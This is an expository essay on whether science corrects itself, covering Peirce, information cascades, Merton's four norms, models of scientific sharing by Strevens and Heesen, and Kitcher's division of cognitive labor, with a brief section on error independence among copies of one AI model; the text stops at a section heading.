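# Mertonian norms and the self-correction of science, among human researchers and among copies of one AI model

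## What it means for science to correct itself

Scientific self-correction is the process of researchers finding and removing errors that their own field has accepted. They repeat experiments, criticize papers, pool the results of many studies and drop theories that fail. The self-correction thesis is the claim that this process is reliable enough to justify trust in science. The thesis could be true even though individual scientists are often biased, ambitious and wrong, because the reliability could come from how they work together. The thesis therefore belongs to social epistemology, the study of how groups and institutions, as well as individuals, come to know things.

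The best-known early statement that science corrects itself comes from Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), an American philosopher who spent 32 years as a physical scientist at the United States Coast and Geodetic Survey. Peirce used "induction" to mean testing a theory by experiment. He granted that its conclusion may be wrong at any stage, but held that "the further application of the same method must correct the error". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, he expected researchers who start from different places and follow the scientific method to eventually converge on the same outcome, and by "truth" he meant that outcome. His example was the speed of light. One person measures it from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons and another with a laboratory apparatus. Their results differ at first but converge as each improves the method. He added that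 nobody can tell during this process how far they still are from the final result.

Mayo (2005), in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, uses a statistical test to explain why more of the same method should correct a mistake. Suppose researchers find more cancer among women on hormone replacement therapy than among women who do not take it, and calculate that chance alone would produce so large a gap less than one time in twenty. They conclude that the therapy raises the risk. If the therapy actually does nothing, the gap was a fluke, and a repeat of the study will produce another like it at most one time in twenty. Three repeats in a row would all do so at most once in 8,000 tries, so researchers who keep repeating the study will discover their mistake.

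The argument works only if somebody runs a test that could have caught the error. On Mayo's reading of Peirce, scientists are justified in accepting a hypothesis when the data agree with it and the test would very probably have revealed an error if the hypothesis were false. Peirce contrasted this with what he called the "pooh-pooh argument", which is to keep a claim because nobody has produced evidence against it. He refused to count that as scientific induction. A claim may go uncorrected in the journals for twenty years because it survived hard tests or because nobody checked it.

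Philosophers have mostly criticized the thesis that science corrects itself, and one difficulty is that it makes two claims. Romero (2016), in *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-Correct?*, describes it as the view that scientific method will refute false theories and will also find closer approximations to the truth. For a simple estimate, the two are the same: someone who draws balls from an urn to learn what share of them is red can correct a bad estimate by drawing more. But an experiment that refutes a theory about the cause of a disease does not supply the right theory. Laudan (1981), in *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis*, traced a tradition of such ideas through nineteenth-century writing on method. Mayo notes that he also distinguished a weaker thesis, on which science only has to be able to tell whether a proposed replacement is closer to the truth than the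 refuted theory, though someone still has to think of the replacement and work on it.

### Three claims under one name

"Science corrects itself" can mean, as Peirce claimed, that errors go away eventually. No delay, however long, counts against this claim, and Peirce himself granted that human perversity could put off agreement indefinitely. But eventual correction is not guaranteed. Romero simulated communities of researchers who repeat experiments and combine the results, and found that the combined estimate may or may not settle on the right value, depending on the community's social structure. Suppose a treatment has no effect and journals print only the studies that found a benefit. Every printed study then found that benefit by chance, and the average of the printed studies stays above zero no matter how many more are done. Bruner and Holman (2018), in *Self-Correction in Science*,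 reply that Romero has misunderstood self-correction. They think it is possible if scientists keep to a norm of truth seeking and commit to developing new means of inference. These conditions require more than continued use of the same method.

Patients and engineers need more than eventual correction. They need errors to be corrected quickly, before many people have acted on them or built further research on them. Removing a wrong dose from the textbooks after forty years counts as eventual correction, but not as quick correction. Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021), in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, write that cumulative self-correction tends to be less efficient in practice than one might naively suppose. *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* gives a harsher assessment: correction does not always happen by default, the credibility of a field can fall as well as rise,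 and "it is obvious that progress is made" is a weak argument. Peirce could accept all of this and still hold that science corrects its errors in the long run. How often criticism and replication correct published mistakes is an empirical question.

Another claim, which doesn't concern change over time, is that the community is more reliable than its members. If so, someone who asks what a field as a whole accepts will be wrong less often than someone who asks a scientist picked at random. If each member of a field is wrong on three questions in ten, while the consensus is wrong on one in ten, the community is more reliable than its members even if it never corrects that one error. Conversely, if everyone in a field always believes the same thing, the shared belief may move slowly toward the truth over a century, but the field is never more reliable than its members during that time.

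Magnus (2007), in *Distributed Cognition and the Task of Science*, uses Ed Hutchins's study of navigation aboard navy ships as a model of how a group could know better than its members. Several crewmen take bearings on landmarks, another coordinates them and writes the bearings down, and another plots lines on a map. Together they find the ship's position, although the men taking the bearings do not fully understand the calculation. Magnus finds a similar picture of science in the work of the sociologist Robert Merton, whose 1942 essay on the norms of scientific conduct is the classic account of science as a social system. Merton rejected the myth that knowledge grows because scientists selflessly pursue the truth.

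### Rational members, irrational group

Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) argue in *The Independence Thesis* that a community of perfectly rational researchers might not itself be perfectly rational, and that a rational community might consist of irrational people. They call the two claims together the Independence Thesis. The independence is logical, meaning that rules for how one scientist should reason do not determine how a scientific community should conduct itself, and vice versa.

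A marble game illustrates the point. Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* takes it from economic research on information cascades. A bag contains red and blue marbles, and people take turns. Each player privately draws three marbles, hears what the earlier players announced, and then announces which color they think is more common in the bag. Players earn a reward if their own answer is right.

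Suppose the first player draws two red and one blue, and announces red. The second player draws two blue and one red. She knows that the first player saw at least two reds, so their six marbles are either three of each color or four red and two blue. Red is the better bet, so she announces red. The third player also draws two blue and one red, hears "red" twice, and announces red. So does everyone after that. If ten people play, and all nine after the first draw two blue and one red, all ten say red even though together they have seen 19 blue marbles and 11 red ones. Each of the nine reasoned sensibly in following the earlier announcements, but by doing so kept later players from learning what they had drawn.

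The trap depends on each draw being weak evidence. Zollman notes that if some player might get evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of announcements, the group will eventually reach the right answer. When experimenters ran the game with real people, the groups wasted information largely as the theory predicts. But some players ignored the earlier announcements and announced their own draw, which helped the players after them.

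That looks like the other half of the Independence Thesis, in which a group gains from a member who reasons less well. Zollman declines to call such players irrational, since they may be acting altruistically. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, doubt real-world stories in which irrational members make a rational group, and suggest understanding cascades as a case of cooperation in the search for knowledge. Their doubt is reasonable, because a player who wants the whole group to do well has good reason to report her own draw. The marble game alone does prove, however, that a group of rational members can fail.

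### Believing a theory and pursuing it

The marble players could only say what they believed, but researchers also choose what to work on. Believing a theory means thinking it true or probably true, while pursuing it means spending time and money on developing and testing it. Peirce already made this distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he described scientists as provisionally adopting a hypothesis to test it, and he wanted them to weigh the cost of the test, a subject he called the economy of research. Suppose a researcher thinks one explanation has a one in ten chance of being true and could test it in an afternoon. She gives its rival a six in ten chance, but testing the rival would take two years. It would be sensible for her to test the first explanation first, even though she does not believe it.

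The gap between belief and pursuit matters even more for a whole community. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) retells a fable by the philosopher Philip Kitcher about chemists who want the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that X-ray photographs give a single chemist a better chance of success than guesswork with toy models. Being rational, they all use X-rays, and "they are still working on the problem". The chemists were right about which method was better, but it may have been a mistake that nobody tried the other. Kitcher went on to model how competition for credit might push some of them to try it.

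Philosophers have long argued about how widely a science should spread its efforts. Thomas Kuhn held that ordinary scientific progress needs commitment to one shared framework, which he called a paradigm. Imre Lakatos wanted rival research programmes to compete as early as possible. Viola presents the two as opposites but admits that this is too simple, since Kuhn also thought that science benefits from replacing its paradigms from time to time. Much of this disagreement is about where the work should go, so a scientist could side with Lakatos and still feel sure which rival programme was right.

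### Three ways in which researchers can differ

People who say that science needs diversity may mean quite different things. Suppose many people in a town fall ill and several teams try to find out why.

All the teams suspect lead in the water, but they agree that one will examine the food instead. This is diversity of pursuit, in which different researchers work on different approaches, whatever each believes. If the water turns out to be harmless, one team will already have started on the next possibility.

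Next, two teams both test the water, one at the northern wells and the other at the southern wells. They pursue the same theory by the same method, but they have seen different evidence. If only the northern wells contain lead, the teams will disagree about the town's water, and they can end the disagreement by exchanging their readings. (The marble players could not do this, because they heard each other's conclusions and never saw each other's draws.)

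Finally, three teams test the same well, which does contain lead. Each test has a one in ten chance of missing it. If every team mixes its own chemicals and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three miss the lead is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a thousand. Independence of error means that one researcher's being wrong does not make another more likely to be wrong on the same question. If the teams instead buy their chemicals from one batch, and the tests fail only when that batch is bad, which is true of one batch in ten, the chance that all three miss the lead is one in ten. That is the same as for a single team, so their three reports are no stronger evidence than one.

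Neither of the other kinds of variety protects against a bad batch of chemicals. The northern and southern teams would both report clean water, and a team that used the same chemicals to look for lead in the food would report clean food. The town would have several approaches and varied evidence, but everybody would be making the same mistake, and exchanging readings would only make them surer of it. Three teams that test the same well, each with its own chemicals, have independent errors but no diversity of pursuit.

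The word "independent" can mislead because it has more than one meaning. *Value of independence between experts* (Wright, 2024) separates two, roughly that experts make up their own minds without giving way to each other, and that they bring different perspectives. Independence of error is a further condition. The three teams at the well may never have spoken to each other, but they bought the same chemicals, so they could all have made the same error.

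### Copies of one AI model

An AI language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training the model on a huge body of text and other data. Many copies of the model can run at once, all with the same weights and so the same training data. The copies can still differ in their prompts, which are the instructions a person or another program gives them, and in their contexts, which are the documents, experimental results and earlier messages they have to work with. For example, one copy can be told to work on the water and another on the food, or one can be given readings from the northern wells and another readings from the southern ones. Random sampling can also lead copies with the same prompt and context to give different answers, because the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and the software picks one partly by chance.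 An error from an unlucky pick may stay with one copy, but an error that training put into the weights is present in all of them. Researchers would have to measure how much of a model's error is shared and whether different prompts or contexts reduce it. This matters for self-correction because human researchers have had different teachers, laboratories and careers, and so tend to differ in their tasks, their evidence and their errors all at once. Someone who sets up a group of copies can easily give them different tasks and evidence without making their errors independent.

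## Merton's four norms and the credit that enforces them

The players in the marble game had a reason to guess well but no reason to tell the others what they had drawn. Scientists usually tell each other what they find. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) attributed this to rules that scientists learn from their teachers and colleagues and enforce on one another.

Merton pointed out that nobody had written these rules down as a code. He inferred them from what scientists wrote about the scientific spirit and from their indignation when a colleague broke a rule. He named four: universalism, communalism (his own word was "communism"), disinterestedness and organized skepticism. Each helps science toward what he took to be its goal, extending certified knowledge. But he thought scientists also obey the norms because they believe them to be right.

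### What each norm demands

Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria settled beforehand, such as whether it agrees with observation, and not by the race, nationality, religion or class of the person who makes it. One of Merton's examples was the Haber process, a way of making ammonia invented by Fritz Haber, a German chemist from a Jewish family. The Nuremberg decrees, which took away the rights of German Jews, could not stop the process from working. Universalism also requires science to admit anyone with the ability to do it, because shutting out able people slows the growth of knowledge. When the Royal Society of London wanted to exclude John Graunt, a tradesman who studied population statistics, King Charles II told it to admit him and any others like him.

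Communalism is the rule that findings belong to the whole community and that scientists must share them. Every discovery draws on earlier work, so no discoverer can claim to be its sole owner. Robert Boyle gave his name to a law of gases, but neither he nor his heirs could decide who used it. The opposite of communalism is secrecy. Merton's example was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left important discoveries unpublished. The novelist Aldous Huxley admired Cavendish's genius but felt that such a man was "selfish and anti-social". Huxley disapproved even though Cavendish had no ulterior motive for his silence, and Merton took this as a sign that Cavendish had broken a rule.

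Merton warned against reading "disinterestedness" as a claim that scientists are unselfish. He knew of no satisfactory evidence that science attracts people of unusual integrity. Scientists work from curiosity, ambition, the wish to help humanity and many other motives. He thought science was special in how the institution controls what people do about their motives. A chemist tempted to invent data to win a prize knows that other chemists may repeat her experiment. Scientists answer mainly to other experts, while doctors and lawyers deal with clients who cannot check their work.

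Organized skepticism requires the scientific community to suspend judgment on every claim until its members have tested it against evidence and logic. No subject is exempt, and Merton thought this was why science comes into conflict with churches, businesses and governments, which want people to respect some beliefs without examining them.

### The politics of the essay

Merton first published the essay during the Second World War, under the title "Science and Technology in a Democratic Order". He quoted a claim from Nazi Germany that the founders of research in physics, from Galileo onward, "were almost exclusively Aryans". The word "almost" left room for some non-Aryan founders, and Nazi writers got around this by contrasting a realistic Aryan science with a dogmatic non-Aryan one. Merton commented that even people who reject impersonal standards everywhere else feel obliged to pay lip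 service to them in science. He suggested, as a provisional assumption, that science has the best chance to develop in a democracy whose values match its own, but he acknowledged that Louis XIV and Peter the Great had also founded scientific academies.

Turner (2007), in *Merton's `Norms' in Political and Intellectual Context*, reads Merton's essay as a contribution to the political arguments of its time. In Turner's reading, Merton was arguing against the view on the Left that science is a model for society, and against the American Left's view that complex societies need regulation but science should be free of control. Turner says Merton's answer was that scientists already police science intensely, and that science needs protection because its special ethos may conflict with democratic demands. Turner calls this a liberal argument in the language of the Left, which may be why one of the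 norms is called "communism".

If Turner is right, the essay was partly a plea to leave scientists alone, which would have given Merton a motive to describe their self-policing favorably. His description may still be accurate, but it needs evidence that he did not supply.

### How credit enforces the norms

On Merton's account, a scientist can own only the recognition for a finding, not the finding itself. Recognition comes from other scientists, who cannot give it for something they have never heard of, so she has to publish. Once she does, anyone can use the finding.

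The priority rule makes this urgent, because it gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In a 1957 paper on priority disputes, Merton quoted the French scientist François Arago, who said that such disputes "may depend on weeks, on days, on hours, on minutes" (repeated in Heesen 2017, *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*). Whoever comes second gets no credit, so a scientist who holds back a finding for a month may lose all the credit for it.

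Scientists wanted priority before they had a norm of sharing. In 1610 Galileo saw Saturn as a triple star and published the discovery as an anagram. If somebody else claimed the same discovery, he could unscramble the letters to prove he was first, and meanwhile no rival could build on it. The first scientific journals appeared in 1665, when many researchers still prized secrecy. Heesen follows Merton in dating the norm of open communication to about that time.

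Publication also shows a scientist's work to the people best able to find fault with it. Merton thought this keeps selfish people honest, because a result has to survive the scrutiny of rivals who would like to replace it. Most scientists also internalize the norms, so breaking one brings guilt as well as the risk of exposure. But credit supports the four norms unevenly. It gives scientists a strong reason to publish and a weaker reason to check what others have published, since whoever repeats an experiment is not the first to report the result.

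Merton supported his account by citing "the virtual absence of fraud in the annals of science". That record includes only detected fraud, so it could mean either that scientists seldom cheat or that they seldom get caught. The journalist Maura Lerner described a later anonymous survey in which 33 percent of US scientists admitted to breaking rules, large or small, in the previous three years. The violations ranged from claiming credit for someone else's work to changing results under pressure from a sponsor, while falsified research was uncommon. Fabricated data may be as rare as Merton believed, but scrutiny by rivals does not prevent a good deal of lesser misconduct.

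### Sharing as a social contract

Credit clearly gives scientists a reason to publish a finished discovery, but it is less clear that it gives them a reason to share anything earlier. Strevens, in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, argues that before the discovery it gives them a reason not to share, because a scientist who shows her rivals a half-solved problem helps them overtake her. It is in her interest to keep her data, methods and hunches secret until she makes the discovery and then publish everything, whereas society would like her to share both before and after.

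In an invented example, two laboratories want to make the same discovery, and the one that makes it will receive 100 units of credit. If both keep their data secret, each has a 30 percent chance of success, and there is a 40 percent chance that neither succeeds. If both share, each has a 40 percent chance. If only one shares, its chance is 20 percent and its rival's is 50 percent. Secrecy therefore raises a laboratory's expected credit from 40 units to 50 if the other shares, and from 20 to 30 if the other does not. So both keep their data secret and expect 30 units each, although each would have expected 40 if both had shared.

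Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Strevens proposes that scientists escape it through something like a contract, in which each agrees to share if the others do. Nobody signs anything, but the norm of communalism has the same effect because colleagues disapprove of secrecy and may punish it. In the example, the punishment would have to take more than ten units of credit from a secretive laboratory.

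Instead of sharing everything, scientists could agree to exchange, for instance, equal amounts of information. *Openness Norms in AGI Development*, an essay on whether companies that develop advanced AI would share their research, reports that Strevens thinks only a few kinds of contract are easy enough to run on the scale of science. A rule of equal exchange would need somebody to decide what counts as a unit of information. This is a reasonable practical point, but in his mathematics he compares sharing everything only with sharing nothing, and some arrangement in between might be better than either.

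Scientists have a reason to accept the contract because sharing makes it more likely that somebody succeeds, and each of them can get part of the gain. But a laboratory that would almost certainly succeed alone has little to gain from the contract and could lose its lead. Colleagues will also find it hard to punish a laboratory for hiding data they do not know about.

### Heesen's model

Heesen doubts that scientists need a contract, because a large discovery can often be published in parts. Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the theory of the laser before a working device existed, and got the credit for it. They then lost the race to build the device, at least partly because their paper had spurred on other teams. Publishing an intermediate result brings credit now but gives up an advantage in the next stage. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, found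 that in some simple situations even selfish scientists should publish. When the stages differ in difficulty or reward, the best strategy may be to keep quiet.

In Heesen's model, the Intermediate Results Game, any number of scientists working at different speeds compete to finish a project. Its stages come in a fixed order, and each carries a certain amount of credit. A scientist who completes a stage can publish it or hide it. If she publishes, she gets the credit for that stage and any earlier unpublished stages, and everyone else can go on to the next stage. If she hides it, she can start on the next stage while her rivals are still working on the old one, but one of them may finish the old stage, publish it and take the credit. Whoever completes the last stage always publishes.

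How long a stage takes depends partly on luck. The chance that a scientist is still working on it after time t is e^(−λt), where λ is her speed at that stage, and the stage takes her 1/λ on average. Heesen cites studies that found this assumption fits the rate at which scientists produce papers and patents well. The assumption also makes the game easy to calculate, because a scientist's chance of finishing her current stage before anyone else finishes theirs is her speed divided by the sum of everyone's speeds. If her speed is 3 and her only rival's is 1, she has a three in four chance of finishing first.

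Suppose Ann and Ben are equally fast and the project has two equally hard stages worth 16 units of credit each. Ann has finished stage one. Ben is still working on it and will publish as soon as he finishes. If Ann publishes now, she gets 16 units and has an even chance of getting the other 16, so she can expect 24. If she hides her result, she has an even chance of finishing stage two before Ben finishes stage one, in which case she gets all 32. Otherwise Ben gets the 16 units for stage one and they race for the other 16, of which she can expect 8. Hiding therefore gives her an expected ½ × 32 + ½ × 8 = 20 units, so she should publish.

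Suppose that stage two takes only a third as long as stage one but still brings 16 units. Publishing is still worth 24 units to Ann. But if she hides her result, she now has a three in four chance of finishing the project before Ben catches up. Hiding is worth ¾ × 32 + ¼ × 8 = 26 units, so she should hide it.

The difference between the two projects is what Heesen calls Proportional Credit. Write cⱼ for the credit for stage j and λᵢⱼ for the speed of scientist i at that stage. The condition is that, for every scientist and for every stage j that comes before a stage j′,

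cⱼλᵢⱼ ≥ cⱼ′λᵢⱼ′

A stage takes 1/λ on average, so each side of the formula is the credit for a stage divided by its expected time. The formula requires that no later stage earn credit at a higher rate than an earlier one. In Ann's first project the two rates are equal, and in her second project the rate for stage two is three times the rate for stage one. The condition is stricter than necessary for Ann, since hiding becomes the better choice only when stage two is more than twice as quick as stage one.

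When the condition holds, scientists who care only about credit will publish every stage as soon as they complete it. Heesen (2017), in *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game*, proves that this is the game's only equilibrium, the only combination of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. The equilibrium is also strict, so anyone who starts hiding results while the others publish will lose credit.

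This holds even when one scientist is much faster than another. The table gives each scientist's expected credit, with the faster scientist's first, when there are two stages worth 16 units each. One scientist works three times as fast as the other, and neither can see whether the other has secretly finished a stage.

| | Slower scientist publishes | Slower scientist hides |
|---|---|---|
| **Faster scientist publishes** | 24, 8 | 26¼, 5¾ |
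| **Faster scientist hides** | 23¼, 8¾ | 27, 5 |

The slower scientist does better by publishing, whatever the faster one does. The faster one would do better by hiding if the slower one hid too (27 units against 26¼). But the slower one will publish, so the faster one also does better by publishing (24 units against 23¼).

Few scientists calculate like this, so Heesen also considers simpler behavior. Scientists play the game repeatedly, mostly doing what they did last time. Occasionally one of them tries something else and sticks with it if it brings more credit than the previous round. If they experiment rarely enough, then in the long run they will all publish in almost every round.

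Strevens and Heesen therefore disagree about what kind of rule communalism is, which Heesen explains with a distinction from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. Many people would stop sharing their food if nobody expected it of them, even if they knew that most others shared. But if everyone else drives on the right, a driver will want to do the same whether or not anyone expects it. Strevens treats sharing results as similar to sharing food, while Heesen treats it as similar to driving on the right.

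Heesen suggests finding out who is right by looking at which scientists object to secrecy. In his game, the credit that a secretive scientist loses goes to her direct competitors, so they have no reason to complain. Scientists on neighboring projects do, because they wait longer for results they could use. If sharing instead rests on a contract, her direct competitors should object most, because she has treated them unfairly.

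### Where credit fails to make scientists share

Heesen's result depends on how credit is divided, and he admits that Proportional Credit may not hold. Scientists often reward a contribution for its value to society rather than its difficulty, and whoever completes the final step may get a large share of the credit. It can then be rational to hide the earlier steps. Heesen's model also assumes that somebody always completes the project. Strevens's model allows for failure, which Heesen concedes is more realistic. He leaves open whether his own result would hold if projects could fail.

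Another objection, from Strevens, is that scientists who share only for credit will share nothing until they have a publishable result, and even then will keep back raw data and details of method that journals don't usually print. Heesen replies that scientists mostly do keep these things back, so there may be no norm of sharing them to explain. This reply works as a defense of his theory, but it concedes a lot, because anyone who wants to check a published result needs those data and details. He proposes giving scientists credit for sharing them.

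Money can change the calculation too, because some findings are valuable only while competitors lack them. In her first project Ann could expect 24 units of credit if she published and 20 if she kept quiet, so a payment for secrecy that she valued at more than 4 units would be enough to keep her quiet. In 1942 Merton called communalism incompatible with treating technology as private property, and cited an 1897 court decision that an inventor may withhold knowledge from the public. Some scientists, including Einstein, had taken out patents so that their work would stay available for public use.

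Commercial work has since spread within universities. *A New Reward System in Academic Science*, based on interviews with 61 academic scientists at four universities, describes this work as bringing new rewards, norms and career prospects. Bright and Heesen (2023), in *To be Scientific is to be Communist*, argue that commercial research is distinct from academic research and often a worse way of gaining knowledge. *Openness Norms in AGI Development* tentatively concludes that Strevens's model fits companies that develop AI better than Heesen's does.

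### Do scientists follow the norms?

Heesen cites surveys in which over 90 percent of scientists recognized a norm of sharing, and adds that a smaller majority consistently follow it. Critics of Merton have asked whether scientists also recognize norms opposite to his.

Ian Mitroff, an American management scholar, spent three and a half years interviewing 42 prominent scientists who studied the moon rocks from the Apollo missions. He published the results in 1974 and proposed that each of Merton's norms has a counter-norm. The counter-norm to universalism is particularism, which means judging a claim by who made it. Secrecy opposes communalism, self-interest opposes disinterestedness, and organized dogmatism opposes organized skepticism. Mitroff thought science may need both sets, and did not regard the counter-norms as mere misconduct. A researcher with no attachment to her theory, for example,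 might drop it at the first bad result, before anybody had tested it properly. But his subjects were an elite group working on one famous project, and interviews are better evidence of what people approve of than of what they do.

Melissa Anderson and her colleagues asked a much larger group about the norms and counter-norms. *Normative dissonance in science* (2007) reports their survey of 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The survey asked how far respondents agreed with the norms, followed them, and thought other scientists followed them (Center for Effective Global Action, *How closely do we conform to Merton’s norms?*). The gap was particularly wide between the ideals respondents professed and what they thought other scientists typically do. On average, they saw others' behavior as closer to the counter-norms than to the norms, and competitive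 fields showed more counter-norm behavior. *Extending the Mertonian Norms* (Anderson, Ronning and colleagues, 2010) argues for two further norms. They are governance as opposed to administration, which concerns who makes the decisions, and quality as opposed to quantity, which concerns how scientists judge work.

The survey does not prove that most scientists break the norms. People tend to judge themselves more kindly than they judge others, and one notorious cheat can affect what twenty colleagues report about "other scientists". But what scientists believe about their colleagues matters even if it is mistaken. Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow only if they believe enough others follow it. If researchers think their colleagues keep secrets, they may no longer want to follow the norm against secrecy. On Heesen's account, they would still publish because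 they would still want the credit.

Competition for credit may make scientists less open. Anderson, Ronning and colleagues (2007) held group discussions with 51 early- and mid-career US scientists for *The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists’ Work and Relationships*. The participants said that competition contributes to strategic game-playing and to a decline in free and open sharing. This seems to count against Heesen's theory that competition makes scientists share. Heesen could answer that his theory covers only results that earn credit, and that scientists may publish those while holding back data, materials and ideas.

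Adherence to universalism is also mixed. Hillmert (2021), in *The “Normative Structure” of Social Science*, finds that equal opportunity has become a widely shared aim at Western universities, but the proportion of women typically falls with each career step. He warns that the causes are complex. He thinks the social sciences increasingly recognize Merton's norms but have not fully put them into practice.

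Michael Mulkay, a British sociologist, drew a more radical conclusion in a 1976 paper, *Norms and Ideology in Science*. He argued that Merton's norms are a vocabulary scientists use to justify themselves, criticize others and persuade outsiders to leave science alone, not rules that govern how scientists behave. A laboratory that releases its data at once can appeal to openness, and one that holds them back for a year can appeal to the duty to check its results. If scientists can find a respectable principle for either choice, the principle does not explain which one they made.

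Schendzielorz and Reinhart (2021) reply in *Relating Democratic and Scientific Ethos in Academic Self-Governance* that a norm can be effective even though people often break it, and that its force shows in how others react to violations. Merton had made the same argument about the First World War, when German, French and English scientists accused each other of nationalistic bias. The accusation was an insult only because they all accepted that nationality should not matter in science. Merton had also said that scientists internalize the norms to varying degrees, so he never predicted perfect obedience.

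This is a good reply to the mere observation that scientists break the rules. But if both obedience and indignant reactions to disobedience count as evidence for a norm, its defenders need to say what would count against it. The obvious test is what happens to people who break it. A norm of sharing has some force if scientists who hide their data lose their colleagues' trust, but not if they win promotion and nobody minds. Neither surveys of what scientists approve of nor Mulkay's point about vocabulary can settle this.

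Part of the dispute comes from the word "norm". Gobatie (1985), in *Mertons̓ normative structure and the contemporary scientific enterprise*, objects that Merton used it both for what scientists do and for what they ought to do. Schendzielorz and Reinhart instead look for the norms in procedures such as peer review, in which other experts assess a paper before a journal accepts it. If an editor removes the author's name from a manuscript, the reviewer has a harder time judging the work by who wrote it, whether or not the reviewer believes in universalism.

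## How competition for credit spreads scientists across rival approaches

Credit gives scientists a reason to publish what they find, and it can also affect what they choose to work on, because a prize is harder to win when many others pursue it the same way. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) argued that scientists who want fame may therefore spread themselves across rival theories and methods better than scientists who want only the truth.

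### The phlogiston story

In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe favored the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 Antoine-Laurent Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced it. Kitcher imagines that just before noon on April 23, 1787, the phlogiston theory had a probability of 0.51 and the new chemistry 0.49, and that at noon Lavoisier did an experiment that reversed the numbers. If every chemist rationally worked on the more probable theory, they would all have worked on phlogiston that morning and switched to the new chemistry once the news spread.

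Kitcher imagines a philosopher-monarch with the power to direct all research. (Someone who runs a group of AI researchers really has that power.) With the evidence so evenly balanced, this ruler would want some chemists to develop each theory. Kitcher thinks real science has benefited from people who held out. Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston in the 1790s, probably for longer than was reasonable, and so gave the theory every chance. In the 1920s and 1930s, the geologist Alexander du Toit kept working on continental drift, although geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move a continent.

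All the chemists could believe the likelier theory while some of them pursued the other. But Kitcher argues that someone who wants true beliefs for herself has no reason to spend time on a theory she thinks is probably false, unless she considers what other people are doing. This is slightly too strong, given Peirce's point about tests that take little effort. If the two theories take equal effort to pursue, though, Kitcher is right that her reason for pursuing the less likely one has to depend on what the rest of the community is doing.

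He therefore compares two ways of distributing scientists across the options. In the individually rational distribution, each scientist picks the option she judges best. The community optimum is the distribution that gives the community its best chance of success.

### Calculating the community optimum

For the mathematics Kitcher turned to his fable of the chemists who all use X-rays to find a molecule's structure and leave guesswork untried. Suppose there are N chemists, of whom n use X-rays and the other N − n use guesswork. Each method has a return function, which gives the chance that the method finds the structure if a certain number of people use it. The chance is zero if nobody does. It rises with each additional person and levels off at a ceiling, p, which may be well below 1 because the method may not work however many people try it. A simple function with this shape is

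p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

where k measures how quickly the method responds to effort. Each additional chemist adds less than the one before.

Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of finding the structure is the sum of the two returns:

p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) + p₂(1 − e^(−k(N−n)))

Moving a chemist from guesswork to X-rays is worthwhile as long as X-rays gain more from the move than guesswork loses. At the best split the two are equal. A little more effort on X-rays adds kp₁e^(−kn) per person, and a little more on guesswork adds kp₂e^(−k(N−n)). Setting these equal and taking logarithms gives ln p₁ − kn = ln p₂ − k(N − n), and therefore

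n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

If the ceilings are equal, half the chemists should use each method. If X-rays have the higher ceiling, the community should still divide as long as ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. This condition is more likely to hold when the community is large, the methods respond quickly to effort, or the ceilings are close together.

In an invented example (the numbers are not Kitcher's), there are 20 chemists, k is 0.1, and the ceilings are 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for guesswork. The formula gives n = (2 + 0.511)/0.2, or about 12.6, and the best whole number is 13. With 13 chemists on X-rays and 7 on guesswork, the chance of success is 0.364 + 0.151 = 0.515. If all 20 use X-rays, it is 0.432.

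Kitcher considers several definitions of individual rationality. A rational chemist might pick the method with the higher maximum chance of success. She might pick the one more likely to succeed if she worked alone, which is X-rays, at 4.8 percent against 2.9 percent. Or she might look at how many chemists are already using each method and join the one that would be more likely to succeed with her help. If the chemists choose one after another, each of these rules sends all 20 to X-rays. The discrepancy would disappear if a chemist counted as rational only when she did what was best for the community, but Kitcher objects that this is an ideal of altruism, quite different from what philosophers have usually meant by rationality.

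### What prize-seekers do

In a neighboring country, Kitcher's story continues, the chemists are ruthless egoists who want the prize for finding the structure. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of being the winner. Choosing a method is therefore like buying a ticket in a lottery. A chemist who uses X-rays wins with probability p₁(n)/n, and she will switch to guesswork if

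p₂(N − n + 1)/(N − n + 1) > p₁(n)/n

In the invented example, suppose all 20 chemists start on X-rays. Each has a 2.2 percent chance of the prize (0.432 divided by 20), but the first to switch to guesswork would have a 2.9 percent chance, so somebody switches. A second, third and fourth chemist can also do better by switching. The 16 left on X-rays each have a 2.5 percent chance and would have only 2.4 percent as the fifth guesser, so nobody else moves. None of the four guessers wants to go back either.

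| | X-rays | Guesswork | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the better method | 20 | 0 | 0.432 |
| Prize-seekers | 16 | 4 | 0.498 |
| Community optimum | 13 | 7 | 0.515 |

Self-interest has closed about four fifths of the gap. It does not close the rest because a prize-seeker considers her own share of the prize rather than how much she adds to the community's chance of success. The sixteenth chemist on X-rays adds 1.1 percentage points to that chance, but would add 1.9 as the fifth guesser. She stays because most of what she stands to win on X-rays would otherwise go to her colleagues.

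This hardly matters when methods respond quickly to effort. If k in the example is 1 instead of 0.1, the best split is 10 and 10 and the prize-seekers settle at 13 and 7, but both splits succeed with a probability of almost exactly 0.8. If everyone worked on X-rays, the probability would be 0.5. Kitcher shows that when k is large, the number of prize-seekers on the better method is close to p₁N/(p₁ + p₂). If the ceilings are also nearly equal, the community does almost as well as it could.

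### Large communities can get stuck

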